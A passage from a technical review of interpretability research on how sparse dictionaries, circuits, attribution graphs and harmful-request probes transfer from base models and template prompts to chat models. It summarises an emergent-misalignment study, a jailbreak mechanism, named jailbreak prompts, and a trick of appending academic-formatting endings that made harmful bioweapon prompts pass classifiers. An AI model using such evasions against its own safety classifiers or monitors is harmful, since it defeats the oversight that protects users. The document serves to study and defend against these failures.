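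Training a dictionary on specialised text can make it worse on other text. When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the small physics sample, results improved on similar papers but got worse on physics questions written as instructions. They suspect that the dictionary had overfitted to the layout of the sample. A dictionary trained on one collection of chats might overfit in the same way. In the Qwen study, the LMSYS dictionary was also clearly worse than the Pile dictionary on web text.

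Other results support specialisation. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), domain-specific dictionaries for two Gemma models explained 15–20% more variance than Google's general ones. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids training a full specialised dictionary by adding a small one that learns what the general dictionary misses. Additions for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates changed performance on general text by less than 1%. The same method might supply missing chat concepts, although none of the three domains involves conversations with an assistant.

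### A web-text dictionary that contained the concept

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the GPT-4o dictionary described earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers wanted to know which latents were responsible, and their search had four steps:

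1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and calculate how much the average strength of each latent changed.
2. Rank the latents by this increase and keep the top 1,000 of 2.1 million.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether misbehaviour rises, and subtract it in the fine-tuned models to see whether misbehaviour falls.
4. Label the latents that pass by reading the passages on which they are strongest.

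The third step is the causal test. A latent could become stronger after fine-tuning merely because the model now uses different vocabulary. If adding its direction produces the behaviour in a normal model, and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour in a misaligned one, the direction helps cause the behaviour. The researchers limited the size of each intervention so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, since incoherent answers can look like misbehaviour.

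The researchers call the most effective of the ten remaining latents the "toxic persona" latent. On web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activation rose noticeably when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the usual test still found no misaligned answers at that level. A dictionary fitted only to a base model's activations on pretraining documents had therefore captured something that controls how chat models answer users.

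Two differences could reconcile this with the refusal result. The GPT-4o dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the Qwen dictionaries and 340 times as much training text, so it had room for rarer concepts. Villains and sarcastic narrators are also much more common on the web than a user's harmful request followed by an assistant's refusal. Both explanations fit the frequency account, and the two studies can't show which matters more. Kissane and colleagues suggested repeating their test on wider dictionaries as future work.

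The search could also only select from latents in the dictionary, so it would have missed any relevant concept that the dictionary lacked. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could detect it easily, and had fine-tuned the models only briefly. In a further experiment, some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that counted as misaligned, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. The researchers think these answers had a different cause, connected with incoherence.

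### Old latents on new inputs

A chat model may also use an old concept in a new situation. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly keeps the base model's concepts and changes when they are active. They trained web-text dictionaries, each with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed markedly. These were 12.7% to 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer.

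The first of their two measures compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

$$ER = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\, \hat{x}_{chat})}{\text{MSE}(x_{chat},\, x_{base})}$$

A value below 1 means that the dictionary comes closer to the chat activation than the base activation does. The second measure is the overlap between the sets of active latents in the two models:

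$$IR = \frac{|A_{base} \cap A_{chat}|}{|A_{base} \cup A_{chat}|}$$

The error ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the overlap from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, an overlap of 0.1 means about 18 latents in common, and 0.5 means about 67. So the dictionary describes the changed activations, but partly with different latents. The evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing new is weaker, because an error ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 leaves a good deal unexplained, and any concepts new to the chat model could be in that remainder.

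The team then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the latents that activated more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. They combined the directions of the latents in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Latents combined | Cosine similarity, latents chosen on the base model | Cosine similarity, latents chosen on the chat model |
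|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both lists. In interventions on the chat model, the approximation from the second list controlled refusals far better than the one from the first. This supports the idea that latents learned from a base model take on a role in refusal after chat training. However, the chat model received the prompts in its template, whereas the base model received them as plain text, so the format may explain some of the difference between the lists.

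The numbers are also consistent with the Qwen study. The best combination of 64 latents has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it explains only 26% of that direction (the square of the similarity). A web-text dictionary can represent refusal poorly even if it contains latents that influence refusal.

When researchers apply a web-text dictionary to a chat model, drift in a latent's meaning is harder to notice than a missing concept. The dictionary reconstructs the activation reasonably well and a familiar latent fires, but the latent's label may describe only what it responded to in the base model.

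### Fitting one dictionary to two models

Crosscoders are dictionaries that researchers fit to a base model and its chat version at the same time. Each latent $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{base}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version in which the encoder computes a strength from each model's activation and averages the two. If the chat model uses a concept and the base model doesn't, the base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers have therefore counted latents with a near-zero base direction as "chat-only", meaning chat training created them.

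*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, shows that this rule can fail. The original training method penalises each active latent by

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

This can produce false chat-only latents in two ways. In the first, which the team calls complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty shrinks its base direction to zero. Its contribution to the base model then ends up in the reconstruction error. In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only latent and uses other latents for the same concept in the base model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it can be the same for one shared latent as for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together.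 If every direction has length 1 and every latent has strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 in both cases.

To detect false cases, Minder and colleagues take a supposed chat-only latent and find the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits some target $y$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - y_i \rVert^2$$

They calculate $\beta$ first with the base model's reconstruction error as the target, then with the chat model's error, leaving this latent's contribution in that error, and divide the first $\beta$ by the second. A genuine chat-only latent gives a ratio near 0, because it explains nothing that the base reconstruction missed. A high ratio indicates shrinkage. To look for decoupling, they repeat the calculation with the reconstructions as targets. A latent passes if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

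The team trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and chats. With the original penalty, 3,176 latents looked chat-only, but most failed the test. A second method, BatchTopK, does not penalize the length of the directions. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch, so representing one concept with two latents uses two places instead of one. Most of the latents that looked chat-only under this method passed the test. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that lead to refusal.

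These latents also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added groups of them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. On the first nine tokens they scored in each reply, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Using every latent in the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap on these tokens but only 59% over whole replies. The crosscoder therefore misses a considerable part of the difference between the two models, especially later in a reply.

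About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat template tokens. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model only at those tokens worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. These results support the earlier concern about filters that remove control tokens.

A crosscoder can't show whether chat training creates new concepts or reuses old ones, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. If a concept exists in both models but is active on harmful requests only in the chat model, then only the chat model's activations on those requests contain the concept's direction. The crosscoder may then assign it a chat-only latent, just as it would for a new concept. The latents that pass the test could therefore reflect feature drift.

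Later work has looked for alternatives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that reserving some latents for one model in advance also gives false positives, since many of those latents represent shared concepts. *SAE on activation differences* instead trains an ordinary dictionary on the chat activation minus the base activation. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced latents that influenced role-play and expressions of uncertainty, though the findings are preliminary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extended crosscoders to pairs of models with different architectures, training on equal amounts of web text and chats.

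### Labels that depend on the corpus

Even when a dictionary contains the right latent, researchers can give it the wrong label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the same model on text from different sources and labelled each neuron by reading the ten sentences that activated it most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

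Across four collections of text, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in the activation space. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction has any meaning for the model.

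The team gives three reasons for this. Each collection covers only a narrow region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from different regions in different collections. Sentences on similar subjects also lie close together, so the top ten often resemble one another regardless of what the direction represents. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators varied considerably in how many patterns they found.

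Some directions did keep a stable meaning across text collections, but far fewer than any one collection would suggest. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady relationship, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The illusion may be weaker for dictionary latents than for BERT's neurons, because training a dictionary is meant to produce directions with clearer meanings. A label based on web text still needs checking on chats. Wang and colleagues checked their persona latents by reading the passages that activated each one most strongly, in both web text and LMSYS conversations. On web text, one latent activated most strongly on sarcastic remarks that an article or story attributes to someone else. In conversations,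 it activated most strongly on users' instructions to write sarcastically and on the answers that followed. "Sarcasm" is therefore a better label for this latent than "sarcasm in reported speech", which fits only the web text.

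## Whether circuits found on template prompts hold on other prompts and after fine-tuning

Circuits depend on the text researchers use at least as much as the labels of dictionary latents do, because researchers usually find a circuit on prompts that share a single sentence pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-studied case, a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Researchers still use the task this circuit performs as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

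### How researchers find and score a circuit

This is the earlier Mary-and-John example, called indirect object identification. A typical prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The 2022 team generated prompts from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The search for the circuit then went as follows:

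1. Make a corrupted version of each prompt from the same template, with three unrelated names. If Anna and Paul go to the store and Tom gives someone a drink, no answer stands out.
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace what one attention head sends to the output with what it sent on the corrupted prompt. This is called path patching. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head matters.
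4. Repeat this for the heads that feed into the important ones, working back towards the names.
5. Switch off everything outside the resulting circuit and measure the logit difference that remains.

The team found 26 attention heads and described them as carrying out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. Some heads detect the second "John", others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

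The team switched off the other heads by replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted prompts from the same template, a method called mean ablation. The circuit alone kept a logit difference of 3.10 out of 3.56, or 87%. This ratio omits the baseline term in the earlier formula for faithfulness. The averages preserve whatever the corrupted prompts have in common, including the information that a name comes next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between two names when that information is already supplied.

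A high score also doesn't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. When the team switched off all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The team then searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

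### Prompts that should break the algorithm

If GPT-2 small discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary between the two clauses. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. A control sentence that repeated John's name instead caused no similar increase in errors. The explanation found on one template therefore correctly predicted a weakness on another, but it doesn't explain why the model still ranked the right name higher in 77% of cases.

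Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on two kinds of prompt, with 200 of each. John appears twice in both kinds, while Mary appears twice in one and three times in the other.

| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
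| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better on the new prompts than the model it is supposed to explain. This is a failure of faithfulness, because the circuit does not reproduce the model's difficulty with those prompts.

Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the scoring procedure. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. To score the circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it, which also removes the signal from the second "Mary". The circuit then detects only the repeated "John", so it suppresses that name and answers correctly. In the full model, one of the suppressing heads divides its attention about equally between the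 two repeated names.

The team then looked for new circuits on the new prompts. The new circuits contained all 26 of the original heads and added only 10 or 20 connections to the original 110, to carry information from the extra mentions of Mary. They reproduced about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. One head mostly attended to whichever name came first, which helps explain why the model did better when Mary's name came before John's.

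The components transferred well, but the connections and the three-step algorithm did not fully. This is encouraging evidence that circuits hold under small changes in wording, but much weaker evidence that they hold in conversations, because even the altered prompts are two or three short sentences with the same kind of answer.

### Failures within the original template

A circuit can also fail on prompts from the template that researchers used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits perform worst. One was the circuit for indirect objects. Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

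They compared the circuit's predictions with the model's using the KL divergence

$$D_{KL}(M \,\Vert\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

where $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Instead of averages, they filled the switched-off components with activations from a single corrupted prompt, which is called resample ablation. They scored a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts for each circuit, first with the pairs matched as in the original studies and then with any corrupted prompt allowed.

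| Circuit | Mean, matched pairs | 99th percentile, matched | Worst, matched | Mean, any pair | Worst, any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives the tokens the model expects about 1.8 times less probability than the model does, on geometric average, and a divergence of 8.83 means almost 7,000 times less. The prompts that cause such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", while the circuit's is "Jacob". Romantic objects such as kisses and necklaces were especially common among the worst cases, so components outside the circuit may become important when such objects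 appear. The prompts used only eight objects, and others could cause further failures.

The circuit for later years held up far better. On matched pairs, its top answers were permissible years even in the ten worst cases.

Matched prompts for the indirect-object task differ only in the names, not in the place or object. When the corrupted prompt could also have a different place and object, the circuit's mean divergence rose almost ninefold. The published algorithm doesn't use the place or object, so the increase suggests that it omits something. But the test is also harsher, because the components outside the circuit now carry signals from a less similar sentence.

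Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts a test of rare failures needs. To bound the $p$-th percentile of the divergence (written as a fraction), they sort $n$ independent samples from low to high and take the value at position $(p+\epsilon)n$, rounded up. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is no less than

$$1 - e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

An exact calculation gives a smaller number than this simple formula: about 1,050 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% probability when $\epsilon$ is 0.005. Testing for rare failures is therefore practical for short prompts. However, the bound applies only to the distribution sampled, unlike a proof covering all inputs, so a thousand template sentences provide no guarantee about the 99th percentile in a chat product.

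### How the score depends on the ablation

When a circuit scores lower on new text, researchers need to rule out the scoring method as the cause before they blame the text. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

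Switching off individual connections gave substantially higher scores than switching off whole heads. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when the token positions specified in the original circuit were ignored. With mean ablation, averaging over more corrupted prompts raised the score. Miller and colleagues were most concerned that switching off single connections at the specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%. The original score of 87% therefore depended partly on the method used to measure it.

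The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably where the model's logit difference was close to zero.

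Miller and colleagues also tested tiny models that researchers had compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were therefore known in advance. In one of them, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that kind of ablation. It doesn't count when ablation replaces its value with the one from another input, because the two values are the same. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the search and the definition of "correct" used the same kind of ablation. The best circuit therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the prompts.

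Circuits are hard to test on conversations because the test needs a corrupted version of each prompt. The template task has a natural corruption, which replaces the original names with three unrelated ones. A user's request for help with a contract has no obvious equivalent, and each way of corrupting it could define a somewhat different task. If a circuit scored 87% on templates and 50% on chats, the change in how the prompts were corrupted could account for part of the gap.

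### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Chat models differ from base models in both their weights and their inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the weights by running the same prompts through Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in box F", then asks what one box contains. The team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model and evaluated the same circuit in the fine-tuned models.

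| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, small weight update | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero in every model. The base model's circuit explained nearly all of the performance on this task in Vicuna, the chat model in the group. The two arithmetic models improved at the task and used additional heads. Circuits found directly in them had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72.

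The heads also kept the same roles in all four models. Some tracked the position of the right object in the list, and others fetched the object from that position. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match theirs. Fine-tuning had therefore improved an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

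The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a similar box task did far worse on questions about a later object in the list, even though the weights stayed the same. In the Llama study, switching to a chat model's weights lowered the score by only 3 points. The models and scoring methods differ, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, but a circuit can apparently still work after chat training and fail on another version of its task. The Llama study did not use a chat template either, so its score of 0.97 is evidence only about the change in weights.

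Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether locations and directions in the activations, rather than full circuits, survive post-training, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement. They recorded how far each replacement moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Across seven sets of statements, the resulting maps of these effects for the base and chat versions of Llama had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998. The maps matched even on a set drawn from data used in post-training.

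Activations from the base model almost always worked when the team copied them into the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. This suggests that chat training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. In the box task, by contrast, activations from the fine-tuned models worked well in the base model.

The direction that separates true from false statements transferred too. Du and colleagues trained a probe on the base model that scored within four percentage points of one trained on the chat model on all six test sets, and higher on three.

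By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had little effect on Llama's chat model. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse all harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may reflect the harmful content more than a decision to refuse. Transfer was better in an intermediate model trained only on example answers, where adding the base model's direction caused it to refuse 85% of harmless requests.

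These results are consistent with feature drift, in which a model uses its existing concepts in new ways after chat training. Explanations of factual recall from a base model seem fairly safe to apply to the chat model, at least on short statements, but explanations of refusal need to come from the chat model itself.

### Simplified descriptions on unfamiliar data

Explaining a circuit requires finding the right heads and describing what each one does. Researchers often describe a head by reducing its activations to a few dimensions or clusters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions still match the model on new data.

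Researchers trained a two-layer model on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting, and it learned to close each bracket with the right type. They then simplified the model by keeping only the main dimensions of the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

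Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, overstating how well the original model handles deeper nesting. It forced the second layer to attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The problem also appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the dimensions of their attention heads changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not change noticeably more predictions when the Java code was more deeply nested. The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that copies such names left 75% of these predictions unchanged on Java but as few as 61% on the other languages.

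Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why a simplification can be less accurate on unfamiliar data. It uses the main dimensions of familiar data, so it can miss dimensions that matter only elsewhere. And even if the familiar data contains every relevant feature, one that explains little of the variance there can be essential on harder inputs. Dictionaries trained on web text have a similar weakness. The models in this study were very small and the team simplified one component at a time, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost in a large chat model. But agents often copy exact names, for example when they pass a file path from one tool to another.

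### Tracing single prompts in a deployed chat model

Attribution graphs need no template, because each graph explains a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

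The method replaces the model layers that process each token separately with a network of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, it keeps the original model's attention patterns and adds an "error node" at each point to represent what the replacement gets wrong. Researchers then trace back from an output token to the features that contributed to it, remove those with little influence, and group related features by hand.

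For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model and not Haiku itself, the team tested it by intervening on Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

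One of the case studies concerns a jailbreak. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of reading notes on interpretability papers, the graph shows features for grammatical coherence competing with safety mechanisms, and the model completes the grammatical structure before it can refuse. This mechanism matters in deployment, and researchers would be unlikely to find it with prompts about drinks and shops. But one jailbreak can't show how often this competition occurs in others. Anthropic's researchers followed the case study with preliminary work on a jailbreak that failed, reported in *Circuits Updates* (2025).

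Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The team calls its examples existence proofs, meaning that they show a mechanism operates in a particular context but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, for example, the team found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems. Haiku may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the words.

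Using a chat model also doesn't make the inputs realistic. The Dallas prompt is as short as the template sentences used with GPT-2, and *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the study, lists short prompts among the conditions under which the method works best. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can show how information flows from a passage once the model attends to it, but not why the model attended to that passage rather than another. This omission is more serious for longer inputs, such as an agent run with dozens of emails and web pages, where the reason may be what an investigator needs to know.

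## Probes for harmful requests tested on new datasets and unseen jailbreaks

Unlike a circuit or an attribution graph, a probe only has to detect a property, such as a harmful request, not explain how the model processes it. Researchers can therefore test transfer simply by collecting labelled examples from a new source and checking whether the probe still works. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such a test to find out whether dictionaries were useful in practice. They compared ordinary linear probes on raw activations with probes on a few dictionary latents.

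### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

The probes were meant to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if a jailbreak made the model comply, so predicting refusals was not enough. The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with its chat template, and read the activations at layer 20.

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, internal chat data |
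| Jailbreaks | three role-plays, one computer-generated suffix | "evil confidant" and "Pliny" prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | count the words, ignore one instruction | repeat in capitals, list synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites keep the original harmful words but change the task, for example by asking how many words the text contains. A probe that responds only to dangerous vocabulary would flag them by mistake. When jailbreaks of the same type varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones, which made the test harder.

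The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and on new examples from the same sources, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Reading only the control token that ends the user's turn worked about as well as searching the whole prompt, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request there.

The team built the latent probes by ranking latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless training prompts, then fitting a classifier to the top-ranked ones. A probe using a single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could fit it and also did well on new examples from the same sources, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe out of distribution.

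Part of this loss comes from the dictionary itself, whose reconstruction omits information that the probe needs mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's full reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by only 0.002 on new examples from the same sources but by 0.048 out of distribution. On the out-of-distribution prompts, the probe misranked about one in twenty pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, compared with about one in a thousand with the original activation.

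### Retraining the dictionaries on chats

The test first used Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google had trained on the chat model's activations over pretraining text, presented as user prompts with no rollouts. Smith and colleagues worried that this made the comparison unfair, so they trained new dictionaries from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods improved the latent probes by similar amounts, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The out-of-distribution loss from reconstruction fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

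Further changes made no clear difference to the probes. The team tried fine-tuning from either the base model's or the chat model's dictionary, stopping the original training early to keep total training equal, and resetting some latents at random to make room for new concepts. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's training text didn't noticeably help either, so a shortage of relevant examples probably isn't the whole explanation for the remaining gap, although noise in the results could hide a small benefit.

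The team did find that an AI model could describe what the latents respond to slightly better for dictionaries fine-tuned from the base model's set than for those fine-tuned from the chat model's set, as long as no latents were reset. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend training on pretraining text first and then fine-tuning on some chat data, as McDougall and colleagues later did for Gemma Scope 2.

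### Noise, spurious correlations and true signal

A probe can fit its training labels by using noise, spurious correlations or true signal. Noise predicts the labels only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also predicts them in new examples from the same sources, but not in examples from other sources. True signal predicts them in both. The linear probe and the larger latent probes did almost perfectly on new examples from the same sources, so noise can't explain why they differed out of distribution.

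Smith and colleagues had expected latents to do better there. A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and can combine many weak cues, some of them spurious, whereas a probe limited to a few latents must rely on concepts already in the dictionary. If harmful intent were a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the dictionary had a latent for each, training should select those latents and leave out the rest.

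The team suggests several reasons why this failed. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary concepts or represent them poorly. A spurious cue can also have a clean latent of its own, so limiting the number of latents would not exclude it.

The last of these happened in an early version of the data. One of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while Alpaca also contained questions. The datasets also differed in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these cues before the final tests, which helped the linear probe too, so its score of 0.999 partly depends on a cleanup that used dictionaries.

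Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar discovery to attack classifiers in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained the classifiers, mostly on synthetic data, to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. The researchers wrote three endings that activated this latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Classifiers on latents and on raw activations both rated almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless, so the weakness found through the latent was present in both. Endings based on the most influential raw activations, such as thanking the model for its help, were far less effective.

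Ordinary probes can also reveal such cues. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, noticed that a latent for punctuation could often distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. In that dataset, the AI text more often ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. The team could reach the same conclusion by running a probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and looking at where it responded most strongly.

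### Why other linear probes failed

Linear probes do not always transfer as well as they did in the Google test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same sources, but on HarmBench they detected between 0% and 30.5% of harmful requests, depending on the model and training set.

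These figures depend on the threshold, unlike the AUROC that Smith and colleagues report. But a poorly placed threshold can't explain all the errors. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval missed 83.5% of HarmBench requests while flagging 20.8% of harmless prompts from the Dolly dataset. Every missed request scored below every flagged harmless prompt, so the harmless prompt scored higher in at least 0.835 × 0.208, or 17%, of the pairs of one HarmBench request and one Dolly prompt. The AUROC for these two datasets is therefore at most 0.83.

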